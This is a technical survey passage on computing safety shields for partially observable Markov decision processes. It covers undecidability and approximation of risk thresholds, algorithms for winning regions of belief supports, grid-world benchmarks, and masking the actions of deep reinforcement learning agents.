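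The correct method first finds the states from which the agent could stay safe without risk if it knew its state. It then checks whether the agent can reach one of them safely with positive probability. From then on, the agent acts on the assumption that it is in that state, which is correct with positive probability.

### No algorithm for an exact risk threshold

The undecidability of numerical thresholds goes back to probabilistic automata, which amount to POMDPs with a single observation. An agent in such a POMDP learns nothing as it acts, so its policy is a sequence of actions. Paz's 1971 book on these automata contains the result that no algorithm can decide whether some finite sequence reaches a goal with at least a given probability. In 1999, Madani, Hanks and Condon applied this kind of result to planning. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that their theorem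 for planning without observations also makes it undecidable how much total reward an agent in a POMDP can collect when rewards are not discounted.

Those results concern reaching goals and collecting reward. For avoiding bad states forever, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol showed that if an agent receives no observations, then for every rational number λ strictly between 0 and 1, it is undecidable whether some sequence of actions stays safe forever with probability greater than λ. This is a special case of a POMDP, so the problem is also undecidable for POMDPs in general.

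Their proof starts from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle with tiles. Each tile has one string of digits at the top and another at the bottom. The task is to lay tiles in a row, using each kind as often as necessary, so that the top and the bottom spell the same string. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether this is possible. Here is a solvable set:

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
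|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 12 |
| b | 22 | 2 |

Laying a and then b gives 122 in both rows.

In the POMDP, the agent can lay a tile or stop. One set of hidden states handles the top row. Each time the agent lays a tile, it suffers harm with probability one half. Otherwise, the POMDP updates a hidden bit at random so that the probability of a 1 encodes the string so far, as a decimal fraction with the latest digit first. After tile a, this probability is 0.1. Tile b adds two digits, so the new probability is 0.22 + 0.1/100 = 0.221. The POMDP produces it by setting the bit to 1 with probability 0.22 if it was 0 and 0.23 if it was 1. When the agent stops, it is safe forever if the bit is 1 and suffers harm if the bit is 0.

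After two tiles, the agent has survived the coin flips with probability 1/4, so its total probability of staying safe is T = 0.221/4. A similar set of states for the bottom row gives U = (0.2 + 0.21/10)/4, which is also 0.221/4. T and U are equal exactly when the strings are, provided that no string contains a zero.

The last step turns this equality into a threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues combine copies of the two machines, some with safe and harmful outcomes exchanged, to get one process that stays safe with probability 1/2 + (T − U)/2 and another that stays safe with probability 1/2 − (T − U)/2. The probability that both stay safe is 1/4 − (T − U)²/4, which is largest when T = U. They then add a bonus for stopping that is smaller than the penalty for any mismatch in a row of that length. The total exceeds a fixed number only if the agent stops after laying a solution. An algorithm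 that could decide the threshold question would therefore solve every tile puzzle. Mixing in outcomes that are always safe or always harmful moves the threshold to any other λ.

### Approximating the lowest risk

The proof relies on differences that shrink as the row of tiles grows, so it leaves open whether an algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable risk. For safety, Bertrand and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for every POMDP, to within any error ε > 0. They published the work as a book chapter in 2025 and have since expanded it.

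Their algorithm first computes all supports from which zero risk is possible. It then explores the tree of beliefs reachable from the initial one, stopping at a belief when at least 1 − ε of its probability lies on states that together form such a support. From there, the agent can act as if it were in one of those states, with a risk of at most ε. At every other belief, all policies have at least some fixed positive probability of harm, so the probability that a run stays among those beliefs forever is zero. As the algorithm explores deeper, the probability left unaccounted for shrinks, and the lower and upper bounds on the risk converge.

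In one example, the agent never becomes certain that it is in a harmless state. Its belief in that state is 0.5 after one signal, 0.8 after two and 0.93 after three. With ε = 1/8, the algorithm stops after the third signal instead of following the sequence forever. The proof shows that the algorithm finishes, but it relies on a fixed probability of harm that may be doubly exponentially small, so it doesn't give a practical bound on the running time.

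When the agent must instead reach a goal, no algorithm can in general even distinguish a best probability of success above 2/3 from one below 1/3, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. An agent seeking a goal can keep collecting evidence without danger, as the robot with the unreliable look does, so there may be no point at which an algorithm can safely stop exploring.

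| Question about the best policy | Avoid bad states forever | Reach a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Can it succeed with probability one? | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can policies come arbitrarily close to one? | same answer as for probability one | undecidable |
| Can it succeed with probability above λ? | undecidable | undecidable |
| What is its success probability, within ε? | computable | not computable in general |

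With discounted reward, however, an algorithm can compute the best return to any precision, because rewards after step n are scaled by at most γⁿ and the distant future can be ignored. But a discounted penalty for accidents does not measure the probability of an accident, because it gives later accidents less weight. With γ = 0.9, an accident at step 50 counts about half a percent as much as an immediate one.

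### A fixed number of steps

If the guarantee only has to cover a fixed number of steps, exact thresholds become decidable, because there are only finitely many histories to examine. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether a policy can achieve a given expected total reward is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, regardless of time. A designer can express safety as a reward by giving the agent −1 when it first enters a bad state, which makes the expected total reward equal to minus the probability of entering a bad state.

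The algorithm explores the tree of histories one branch at a time, so it doesn't have to store the whole tree. Its running time can still be very long. For example, with four actions and three observations, there are 12²⁰ histories of 20 steps, or about 4 · 10²¹.

### What finite memory restores

Some undecidable entries in the table of objectives arise because a policy may need infinite memory. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent must visit a good state infinitely often and a bad state only finitely often. In each round, the agent can wait for more signals before it commits. If it commits after n signals, it ends up in the bad state with probability 1/2ⁿ. An agent that waits for one signal in the first round, two in the second and so on ends up there with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability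 one the agent visits the bad state only finitely often. A policy with finite memory cannot keep lengthening its waits, so its probability of ending up in the bad state stays above some positive number and it keeps returning there.

Because real controllers have finite memory, Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) asked in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* whether some finite-memory policy succeeds. With this restriction, every entry for Büchi and coBüchi objectives becomes EXPTIME-complete, as do the corresponding questions for all omega-regular objectives. If some finite-memory policy succeeds for a Büchi or coBüchi objective, 2^(6n) memory states are enough.

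For safety, reachability and Büchi objectives with probability one, the agent only needs to remember the current support. For other objectives, the support may not be enough. In one example, six hidden states look alike, and the support contains all six at every step. The agent has two actions, a and b, and must eventually stop visiting two of the states. If it always plays a, always plays b, or mixes them at random in fixed proportions, it keeps visiting those two states forever. Alternating a and b succeeds, but it requires the agent to remember its last action, which the support doesn't record.

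Restricting an agent to finite memory does not make numerical threshold problems decidable. The solution to a tile puzzle is a finite row, so an agent needs only finite memory to lay it, and the undecidability proof still works. Fixing a small amount of memory in advance is a much stronger restriction. According to the title result of *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), it makes it possible to decide even whether an agent can reach its goal with probability arbitrarily close to one.

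### POMDPs in which uncertainty cannot build up

Other researchers restrict the POMDP instead of the policy. *When is Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (2018) considers agents without observations and limits how fast the number of successful runs can grow with the length of the action sequence. If the number grows at most polynomially, an algorithm can decide the threshold question whenever a known gap separates the possible answers. The exact threshold question remains undecidable even for linear growth.

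More recent work focuses on sensors. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if the agent, whatever it does, almost surely learns its exact state again and again. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. The example of the robot in the dark would be strongly revealing if a lamp had some chance of briefly lighting up the room after each action.

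Each such revelation shrinks the belief to a single state, so uncertainty cannot accumulate without limit. In strongly revealing POMDPs, deciding whether some policy achieves an omega-regular objective with probability one is EXPTIME-complete. In weakly revealing POMDPs, the same question is decidable for Büchi and coBüchi objectives, but not for all omega-regular ones. An algorithm can check the strong condition in polynomial time by examining every transition, whereas checking the weak condition is EXPTIME-complete.

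A designer can also add a hypothetical lamp to the model to test whether the original problem is unsolvable. If no policy succeeds with the lamp, none succeeds without it, because an agent can always ignore the extra signals. A policy that succeeds with the lamp may depend on its light, so its success doesn't show that the original problem is solvable.

Numerical questions also become manageable in revealing POMDPs. In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) show that, under the strong condition, an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of meeting any omega-regular objective. They also show that if policies can come arbitrarily close to probability one, some policy attains it. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (September 2026) extends the analysis to average reward over an endless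 run and proves that approximating the best average is EXPTIME-complete.

Such results can hold even if the agent never learns its exact state. Fijalkow and colleagues study posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. In these POMDPs, the support can never grow, and an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal to any precision. The robot with the unreliable look belongs to this class, because looking doesn't move it. Adding the hatch would take it out of the class, because the robot could drop from the room above into either L or R and would observe darkness in both. The class also includes agents that see their state but don't know which of several fixed environments they are in.

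### Consequences for building a shield

A designer who wants to rule out all harm can in principle always compute an exact shield. If too many states look alike to the agent for this to be practical, adding a sensor may help more than using a faster computer.

A designer who sets a threshold on the risk over an endless run has to leave a margin for approximation error. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and an algorithm computes the lowest achievable risk after an action to within 0.001. If the result is 0.0495, the true value may be 0.0505, so the shield should block the action. The shield will sometimes block an acceptable action, but it will never allow one after which no policy can keep the risk within the threshold. But the computed risk assumes that the agent follows the safest policy afterwards. A learning agent generally won't, so checking each action against the same threshold doesn't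 limit the risk of the whole run.

A shield that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead can compute the risk over those steps exactly, but it may allow the agent into a trap just beyond its horizon. With a horizon of one step, for example, it would let the robot drop through the hatch, since the drop itself does no harm.

If the agent must also reach a goal, it is easier to check a requirement that it succeed with probability one than a requirement of 0.95. The 0.95 requirement may allow more policies, but in general no algorithm can even approximate the best probability of success. A designer who needs that probability should first check whether the model is strongly revealing or posterior-deterministic. Both checks require only a pass through the transitions.

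## 2006 to 2021: computing the winning region of a POMDP

Building an exact shield for a POMDP requires computing its winning region, and the number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. Between 2006 and 2021, researchers developed three ways to avoid listing every support. One compresses the graph of supports, another ignores the graph and searches for a single simple policy, and the third, by Junges and colleagues, builds a region from many simple policies. All three handle reach-avoid specifications.

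### The belief-support MDP

Junges and colleagues turn the graph of supports into an MDP they call the belief-support MDP. Each of its states is a set of POMDP states that share an observation. An action gives a positive probability to every support that could follow the current one, and the exact values do not matter. A support is bad if any of its states is bad, and is a goal only if all its states are goal states.

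The moves are the same as in the game on sets, but the next support is random instead of chosen by an adversary, so a look that sometimes fails no longer prevents the robot from reaching its goal.

An algorithm can solve the belief-support MDP by repeatedly discarding supports from which no safe path leads to the goal, much as the 2007 algorithm did for games. Helmert and Nebel's *AI Planning* describes this kind of elimination for problems with visible states.

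For goals, the belief-support MDP can overstate the agent's chance of success. Suppose an agent wants to go upstairs and waits at one of two lifts that look alike. One lift arrives each minute with probability one half, and the other is broken. Waiting leads from the support {working, broken} either back to itself or to {upstairs}. If both outcomes have a fixed positive probability in the belief-support MDP, an agent that keeps waiting there almost surely gets upstairs. But in the POMDP, an agent at the broken lift waits forever.

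A support that wins in the POMDP also wins in the belief-support MDP, but the converse does not hold in general, although Junges and colleagues present the two as equivalent. The converse requires a path to the goal from every state in the support. The 2007 algorithm ensured this by tracking pairs of a support and a true state. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) includes the requirement in its definition of a winning support. Specifications that only require avoiding bad states do not have this problem, because one bad state in a support makes the whole support bad.

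### Compressing the graph with decision diagrams

Researchers in automated planning also worked on this problem. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) studied plans that try something, check the result and try again. At every point in its execution, a strong cyclic plan can still reach the goal, and it ends only there. The paper assumed that the state was fully observable. *Conditional Planning under Partial Observability as Heuristic-Symbolic Search in Belief Space* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Roveri, 2001) had already searched through sets of possible states, but only for plans without loops.

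In 2006, Bertoli, Cimatti and Pistore extended strong cyclic planning, which allows plans with loops, to problems with hidden states. Because an agent may reach the goal without noticing, they defined several versions of the problem, which differ in how much time may pass between reaching the goal and detecting it. In *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015), Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies point out that strong cyclic planning with hidden states is equivalent to almost-sure reachability in a POMDP.

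The 2006 planner stores sets of supports as binary decision diagrams. With n states, a support is a string of n bits, one for each state, and a set of supports is a function that returns yes or no for each string. A decision diagram is a graph that evaluates such a function one bit at a time and stores repeated parts only once. For example, the robot's winning region for the avoid specification consists of the 31 non-empty sets of states without F. Its diagram only has to check that the bit for F is 0 and at least one other bit is 1. Algorithms can compute the successors of many supports at once by operating on the diagrams.

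Chatterjee and colleagues knew of no public implementation of this planner. In 2021, Junges and colleagues in effect rebuilt it with Storm, a program that checks properties of probabilistic models. Their description of the belief-support MDP has one bit per POMDP state and splits each move into two steps. The first step is the choice of an action and an observation, and the second updates all the bits together. Because the exact probabilities do not matter, a single symbol p replaces them, and the diagram needs only the values 0, p and 1.

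The description stays short, but the diagram can become exponentially large because each new bit depends on the old bits of every state that could lead to that bit's state. Storm finished in 6 seconds on a grid world with 37 states, but ran out of its 6 GB of memory on a larger version with 65 states.

### Searching for one simple policy

Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies avoided the graph of supports. Exploring it allows for policies with exponential memory, but many practical problems need very little. They first looked for a memoryless policy, which assigns each observation a set of actions and picks among them at random. The exact probabilities do not matter, so the search only has to decide which actions are in each set.

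This search is NP-complete. It is in NP because the policy is a short table that a graph search can check. Finding an arbitrary winning policy is EXPTIME-complete, so the restriction makes the problem easier in theory. It also allows the use of SAT solvers, programs that look for true and false values satisfying a logical formula. They often handle very large formulas quickly, even though their worst-case running time is exponential.

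The formula uses three groups of variables:

| Variable | Meaning if true |
|---|---|
| A(z, a) | the policy may take action a after observation z |
| C(s) | the policy may bring the agent to state s |
| P(s, j) | under the policy, some path leads from s to the goal in at most j steps |

In the constraints below, z is the observation of state s. The formula by Chatterjee and colleagues starts from a single state. Junges and colleagues adapted it to start from a support and added the constraint for bad states.

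| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| For every z, A(z, a) holds for at least one a | The agent always has an action |
| C(s) holds for every state in the initial support | The policy has to work from all of them |
| If C(s) and A(z, a) hold, C(s′) holds for every possible successor s′ | No reachable state is overlooked |
| C(s) is false for every bad state | The agent never suffers harm |
| If C(s) holds, P(s, k) holds | The goal is always within k steps |
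| P(s, j) holds exactly if some a and some successor s′ satisfy A(z, a) and P(s′, j − 1) | Paths follow the policy |

The last constraint applies to states other than the goal. Goal states satisfy P(s, j) for every j, and no other state satisfies P(s, 0).

For the robot, the solver can choose the actions *look* in the dark, *right* after observing L⁺, and *left* after observing R⁺. The goal then has distance 0, L⁺ and R⁺ have distance 1, and L and R have distance 2, so the formula is satisfiable with k = 2. If the solver also chose *left* in the dark, the third constraint would make C(F) true, which the fourth forbids.

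The formula only requires that a path to the goal exists. As in the games, this is enough for almost-sure success, because an agent that keeps choosing at random almost surely follows such a path eventually. Unlike the belief-support MDP, the formula requires a path from each individual state, so waiting at the two lifts does not satisfy it.

The number k limits the length of the paths. If a solver finds no solution with k = 10, a policy with longer paths may still exist. With k equal to the number of states, the answer is conclusive, but the formula has a cubic number of clauses. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small k and increasing it when necessary.

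Some problems have no memoryless solution. A designer can search for a policy with m memory states by making m copies of every POMDP state, one per memory state, and letting the policy choose how the memory changes. The problem remains NP-complete, but the formula grows with m.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared their SAT-based method with a solver that builds the supports explicitly, with a limit of 30 minutes. In the Hallway problems, a robot in a grid with traps sees only whether there are walls next to it. The explicit solver finished only the smallest of nine instances, with 3,573 states, in 128.9 seconds. The SAT solver took 0.6 seconds for it and solved seven more, the largest with 39,273 states in about 19 minutes. The policies needed only two memory states. In the Escape problems, where a robot must avoid capture by another agent, the policies needed five. The SAT solver handled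 up to 20,739 states, and the explicit solver up to 6,564.

These times somewhat favour the SAT method because they exclude the time for writing the formula, and because Chatterjee and colleagues chose k after inspecting each Hallway instance. The larger drawback for shielding is that the solver returns one policy from one starting point. A shield that allowed only this policy's actions would be safe but would leave a learning agent little to explore.

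The full set of winning supports is more useful. In *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014), Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues studied how to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost when every step has a positive cost. They showed that a designer can compute the set of winning supports first and then run any finite-horizon planner restricted to that set, which is close to shielding the planner.

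### Building a region from shortcuts

The method of Junges and colleagues uses the search for a simple policy as one step in a loop. The solver finds a policy, and the algorithm stores the supports from which it wins. It then adds a shortcut, an extra action that stands for following this policy from now on, and runs the solver again. Their example is a small maze in which an agent looks for cheese:

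| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 (bad) | | 10 (goal) | | 11 (bad) |

The agent can move to any adjacent cell, but it observes only which directions lead to one. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike because each is open to the north and south. Cells 2 and 4 also look alike.

Suppose the agent knows only that it is in 6 or 8. To win, it has to go north, follow the corridor to 3 and then go south through 7. But 7 looks the same as 6 and 8, so a memoryless policy can't treat them differently. If it always goes north in these states, it never gets past 7. If it may go south, it risks entering 9 or 11. The support {6, 8} therefore has no memoryless winning policy.

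In the first round, the solver can find a policy for agents that start in the corridor. The policy goes east in 1, west in 5 and south in 3 and 7. In 2 and 4, it picks east or west at random, because the agent cannot tell these states apart. The agent may wander back and forth, but it almost surely reaches 3 and then the goal. The algorithm stores the supports {1}, {2, 4}, {3}, {5} and {7}. It does not store 6 or 8, where going south is fatal.

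The shortcut leads directly to the goal from any state in which the stored policy wins, and to a bad state from any other. In the second round, the solver can use it in a new memoryless policy, which goes north in 6 and 8 and takes the shortcut in 1 and 5. This policy wins from {6, 8}. It also wins from {6, 7, 8}, because going north from 7 leads to 3, where the shortcut also leads to the goal.

In the real maze, an agent that takes the shortcut switches permanently to the first policy. It has to remember that it has switched, so the combined policy has memory even though the solver searched only for memoryless policies. The resulting shield allows only north in {6, 7, 8}. An agent that has just come down from 3 knows that it is in 7, and the shield allows both north and south.

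Adding shortcuts does not change which supports are winning, because each shortcut stands for something the agent could already do. It also does not wrongly combine policies that work in different states. For example, without a look action, the robot in the dark would have one shortcut that works only at L and another that works only at R, and neither is safe in {L, R}. But if the same policy wins from two supports, it also wins from their union, and the algorithm uses this to store larger sets.

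Junges and colleagues encode the shortcuts in the formula, which avoids rewriting the POMDP after every round. For each observation, new variables determine whether the policy switches to a stored policy after its next action, and to which one. All states with the same observation must switch to the same stored policy, which must win from each of them. The encoding also lets the agent act once and then switch even if the observation stays the same, which a memoryless policy with shortcuts cannot do.

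They also removed the limit k. Each state receives a real number as its rank, and every reachable state outside the goal needs a possible successor with a lower rank, unless the policy switches to a stored policy. Ranks can be arbitrarily large without making the formula longer. The formula now compares numbers, so the algorithm uses an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to such constraints.

Another constraint requires the new policy to win from at least one support that no stored support contains. For each observation, the algorithm keeps only the largest winning supports, as in the antichains used for games. Once it has found a policy, it fixes the actions already chosen and uses the solver to search for further states from which those actions win. Between rounds, it looks for easy additions with a graph search. For example, if one action leads from all states with a given observation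 into states already known to be winning, the algorithm can add this whole set without calling the solver.

### Why part of the region is enough

The regions found this way may not contain every winning support, but a shield can still be built from them. If the agent starts in such a region W, the shield keeps it there by blocking every action that might lead out.

For an avoid specification, W must contain no bad supports and be deadlock-free, meaning that each of its supports has at least one allowed action. If the robot can stay where it is, a region containing only {L, R} is deadlock-free, but a robot that follows that region's shield never reaches the goal. A reach-avoid specification also requires W to be productive, which means that from every support in W, some path of allowed actions leads to the goal without leaving W.

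Suppose that a look always works. The region made up of {L, R}, {L⁺}, {R⁺} and {G} is then productive, since the robot can look and then move away from the edge. It lacks {L} and {R}, which are also winning. After the robot looks and sees that it is at L, staying would lead to {L}, so the shield blocks staying even though it is harmless. The robot remains safe and can still reach the goal. However, if a region lacks the support in which the agent starts, the shield cannot be used at all.

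A productive region guarantees that the agent can reach the goal, but the robot could still stay in {L, R} forever. Junges and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's policy is fair, meaning that in any support it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. They prove that a fair policy under the shield satisfies the reach-avoid specification, and note that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they act randomly. A trained policy that always takes its highest-rated action may not be fair, but it would still avoid all harm because the safety guarantee does not depend on fairness.

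The path to the goal must again exist from each state, although Junges and colleagues state their definition only in terms of paths between supports. Suppose the agent at the two lifts could also take the stairs, but W does not include the stairwell. The shield then allows only waiting, so an agent at the broken lift never gets upstairs, even though a path of supports leads there. The algorithm does not produce such a region, because its ranks require every reachable state to have a path.

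### What the algorithm can miss

The loop stops when the solver finds no policy that adds a support. Some winning supports may still be missing, because each round searches only memoryless policies that can switch to stored ones.

For example, suppose a robot has to open a door by lifting a latch and then pushing. Each push with the latch up opens the door with probability one half, and otherwise the latch falls back down. Lifting a raised latch or pushing against a lowered one sets off an alarm, which counts as harm. The robot knows that the latch starts down but cannot observe its position.

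Alternating between lifting and pushing opens the door almost surely, but a memoryless policy cannot alternate because both situations produce the same observation. Stored policies do not help either. The algorithm can add "latch up" only after storing "latch down", because a failed push leads there, and it can add "latch down" only after storing "latch up". The solver finds the solution if the designer gives the policy one bit of memory by doubling the number of states. With enough memory, the method would find every winning support, but the model could become exponentially large.

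Algorithms that start with all supports and remove the losing ones do not have this gap. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) uses this approach for agents that see their state but do not know which of several environments they are in. Its algorithm works with pairs, each consisting of a state and the set of environments that are still possible. When it removes a losing pair, it also removes every action that might lead to that pair. When the algorithm finishes, every remaining pair is winning.

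Adding a support to the region requires finding only one policy that wins from it, while removing a support requires proof that no policy does, and there can be doubly exponentially many policies. Growing the region also lets a designer who runs out of time use whatever the algorithm has found, whereas a region that is still shrinking may contain supports from which harm is unavoidable.

### Twelve grid worlds

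Junges and colleagues tested their algorithm on two instances each of six problems, using one core of a MacBook Pro with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. In Rocks, an agent must collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones, which it can identify by sampling from an adjacent cell. In Refuel, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery must cross a grid without running out of energy. In Evade, a robot with limited vision must get past a faster agent, and in Intercept, the robot must catch an agent before the agent escapes. In Avoid, the robot must keep away from patrols that move at uncertain speeds. In Obstacle, the robot starts in an uncertain position, moves unreliably and observes only whether it is at a trap or the exit.

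The first number in each name below is the grid size. A second number is the battery capacity in Refuel and the range of vision elsewhere. Times are in seconds.

| Instance | States | Possible supports | Shortcuts, until nothing is added | Shortcuts, until the start is covered | Single SAT search, tuned | Belief-support MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks(4) | 331 | 3.5 · 10⁵ | 19 | 17 | 120 | 400 |
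| Rocks(6) | 816 | 7.7 · 10²⁵ | 753 | 226 | no result | time-out |
| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | 5.6 · 10¹⁴ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 219 |
| Refuel(7,7) | 302 | 7.4 · 10¹⁹ | 3 | 2 | under 1 | out of memory |
| Evade(6,2) | 4,232 | 1.1 · 10⁸ | 142 | 49 | 12 | time-out |
| Evade(7,2) | 8,108 | 4.4 · 10¹¹ | 613 | 576 | 270 | time-out |
| Avoid(6,3) | 5,976 | 1.1 · 10¹⁵ | 167 | 10 | 22 | time-out |
| Avoid(7,4) | 13,021 | 2.9 · 10¹⁷ | 745 | 40 | 53 | time-out |
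| Intercept(7,1) | 4,705 | 6.4 · 10¹⁰ | 116 | 11 | 8 | time-out |
| Intercept(7,2) | 4,705 | 2.7 · 10⁹ | 86 | 2 | 1 | time-out |
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1.1 · 10⁹ | 2 | under 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 2.9 · 10¹⁷ | 30 | under 1 | 195 | out of memory |

The shortcut method finished on all twelve instances. Model checking the belief-support MDP finished on only three, where it took between 3 and about 37 times as long. Junges and colleagues report that the shortcut method found the maximal winning region in their benchmarks. They could obtain the maximal region only by model checking, so this comparison covers at most those three instances, and it is unknown whether the shortcut method missed anything in the other nine.

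The shortcut method's advantage over the single SAT search is smaller than the table's time-outs might suggest. When both methods only had to find a policy from the start, the shortcut method was faster on six instances and slower on five. But Junges and colleagues had picked the best memory size and path length for the SAT search by hand, and did not count the time this took. Obstacle(8), for instance, needed five memory states and paths of up to 50 steps. With a fixed setting of two memory states and 30 steps, the SAT search succeeded on only four instances.

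The number of possible supports is a poor predictor of running time. Obstacle(8) and Avoid(7,4) both have about 2.9 · 10¹⁷, or 2⁵⁸, the number of subsets of 58 states with the same observation. Obstacle(8) took 30 seconds, while Avoid(7,4) took 745 because it has 200 times as many states, and the formula grows with the number of states, not the number of supports. Rocks(6) was slow instead because the algorithm needed 284 rounds and 13,650 solver calls.

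Running the algorithm to the end gives the agent more actions to choose from. In Avoid(7,4), the algorithm had found a winning policy from the initial belief after 40 seconds, together with a region of about 6.9 · 10¹⁰ supports. The final region was about four million times as large. Agents that moved at random under the larger shields never entered a bad state and always reached the goal, though often after many steps.

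### Solvers since 2021

Later researchers have reused this algorithm as a component. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses it to compute productive regions for a planner that chooses its actions while it runs. To handle larger models, Carr and colleagues divide the grid into parts, such as four quadrants for Obstacle(8), and compute a smaller shield for each.

Zhou and colleagues use the belief-support MDP for tasks that never end, such as visiting certain places repeatedly. They leave out supports that their planner does not need. When the agent's current support is not winning, the planner searches for actions that raise the total probability of the states in some winning support, which is a lower bound on the chance of success.

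A newer solver replaces supports with a memory that it constructs itself. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers games with infinitely many states and actions, where listing supports is impossible. In its example, a robot moves towards a wall with two doors, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot gets only one reading of its altitude, from a beacon that is wrong by exactly 1, and never finds out whether the reading is too high or too low.

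The robot can store the reading as a number w and add each later change in altitude to it. Its true altitude is then always w − 1 or w + 1. If it steers w to a value between 1 and 2, one possible altitude lies in the lower door and the other in the upper door, so it passes safely either way. The solver, Verena, first infers from short safe runs what the robot should remember and which hidden states each memory value stands for. It then solves a game with perfect information on the memory values.

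Verena solved 29 of 30 problems from robotics, flight control and network control, either finding a safe strategy or proving that none exists, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. It handles only safety against an adversary, so it corresponds to an avoid specification and cannot ensure that an agent almost surely reaches a goal. It also needs a precise enough description of what the memory means. If Verena recorded only that the altitude lies between w − 1 and w + 1, it could never rule out the wall between the doors, so it could not prove the robot's strategy safe.

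## 2022 to 2023: shields joined to deep reinforcement learning

A winning region separates safe actions from unsafe ones, but it does not identify which safe action earns the most reward. Junges and colleagues had tested their regions on agents that moved at random. Carr and colleagues instead used deep reinforcement learning agents, in which a neural network chooses the actions. They knew of no earlier work that combined a shield with deep learning under partial observability. Their study first appeared in 2022, and they published it at the AAAI conference in 2023.

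### From a winning region to a mask

Two programs, a state estimator and a shield, run alongside the learner. The estimator updates the belief support after every action and observation, and the shield takes the current support and returns the set of allowed actions. The shield needs the estimator's output, but the learner can use either the shield or that output alone, so Carr and colleagues could measure the effect of each separately.

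Suppose the robot in the dark has support {L, R}, and its untrained network gives left a probability of 0.4, right 0.3, stay 0.2 and look 0.1. The shield allows only stay and look. A mask sets the other two probabilities to zero and rescales the rest, so the robot stays with probability 2/3 and looks with probability 1/3. If it looks and finds itself at L, the estimator changes the support to {L⁺}, and the next mask blocks only left. Some learners estimate a value for each action instead of a probability, and choose the allowed action with the highest value.

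*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that several standard algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, so masking is easy to add. Masking also avoids the question of what reward to record when a post-posed shield replaces an action.

The network can receive the latest observation, a vector that encodes the support, or both. With the support as input, it doesn't have to learn to remember earlier observations. In an example from Carr and colleagues, an agent sees either orange or blue at the start and must choose a matching action at the end. The support shows which branch the agent is in, so the task becomes trivial.

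### What the shield guarantees

Carr and colleagues require safety during and after training, so every policy the learner tries must meet the specification. They call a policy admissible if it takes only allowed actions. For an avoid specification, every admissible policy is safe if the agent starts in a winning support, no matter how well the network has learned.

Carr and colleagues' definition restricts which actions a shield may allow, but it doesn't require the shield to allow any. They warn that a shield for an avoid specification may leave the agent stuck, and they use reach-avoid shields instead. A deadlock-free region also prevents the agent from getting stuck.

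For a reach-avoid specification, the guarantee also depends on how the learner behaves, since the robot in the dark could stay forever. An earlier version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, defined a shield as a rule whose admissible policies are all winning, so the shield would have to forbid staying. The published version requires only that allowed actions lead to winning supports, and a separate theorem covers reaching the goal. That theorem again requires a fair policy, but the policy must take every allowed action infinitely often in each state it keeps visiting, not just in each support.

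Junges and colleagues had assumed fairness for supports, but this is not quite enough when the state is hidden. Suppose a ball lies under cup A or cup B, and a robot has to catch it. Lifting the correct cup succeeds half the time, and after every failure the ball moves to the other cup. The support is always {A, B}. A robot that alternates between the cups, starting with A, takes both actions infinitely often in that support. But if the ball starts under B, the robot lifts the wrong cup every time. This policy is not fair for the hidden states, because the robot never lifts A when the ball is there. A robot that flips a coin before each attempt is fair in both senses and almost surely catches the ball.

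How soon a fair learner reaches the goal depends on how it explores. An ε-greedy learner picks a random allowed action with probability ε and its highest-rated action otherwise. If ε is 0.1 and the robot's network rates staying above looking, the robot looks with probability 0.05 at each step, so it takes 20 steps on average to look for the first time. If ε is 0.001, it takes 2,000 steps on average. If the designer sets ε to zero after training, the robot stays forever.

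Reducing ε too quickly during training can have the same effect. If the probability of looking falls from 1/4 to 1/16, then 1/64 and so on, these probabilities add up to 1/3, so the robot has at least a two-thirds chance of never looking.

The theorem therefore gives no bound on the time to the goal. A designer who needs a deadline can compute a shield for a fixed number of steps, but this requires a modified POMDP.

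### What the model has to get right

A shield tolerates wrong probabilities, but the transitions that its model must contain depend on the specification:

| Specification | Transitions the model needs | Effect of a missing transition | Effect of an extra transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | every real one, possibly others | may allow harm | may block harmless actions |
| Reach-avoid | exactly the real ones | may allow harm | may also let the agent lose its way to the goal |

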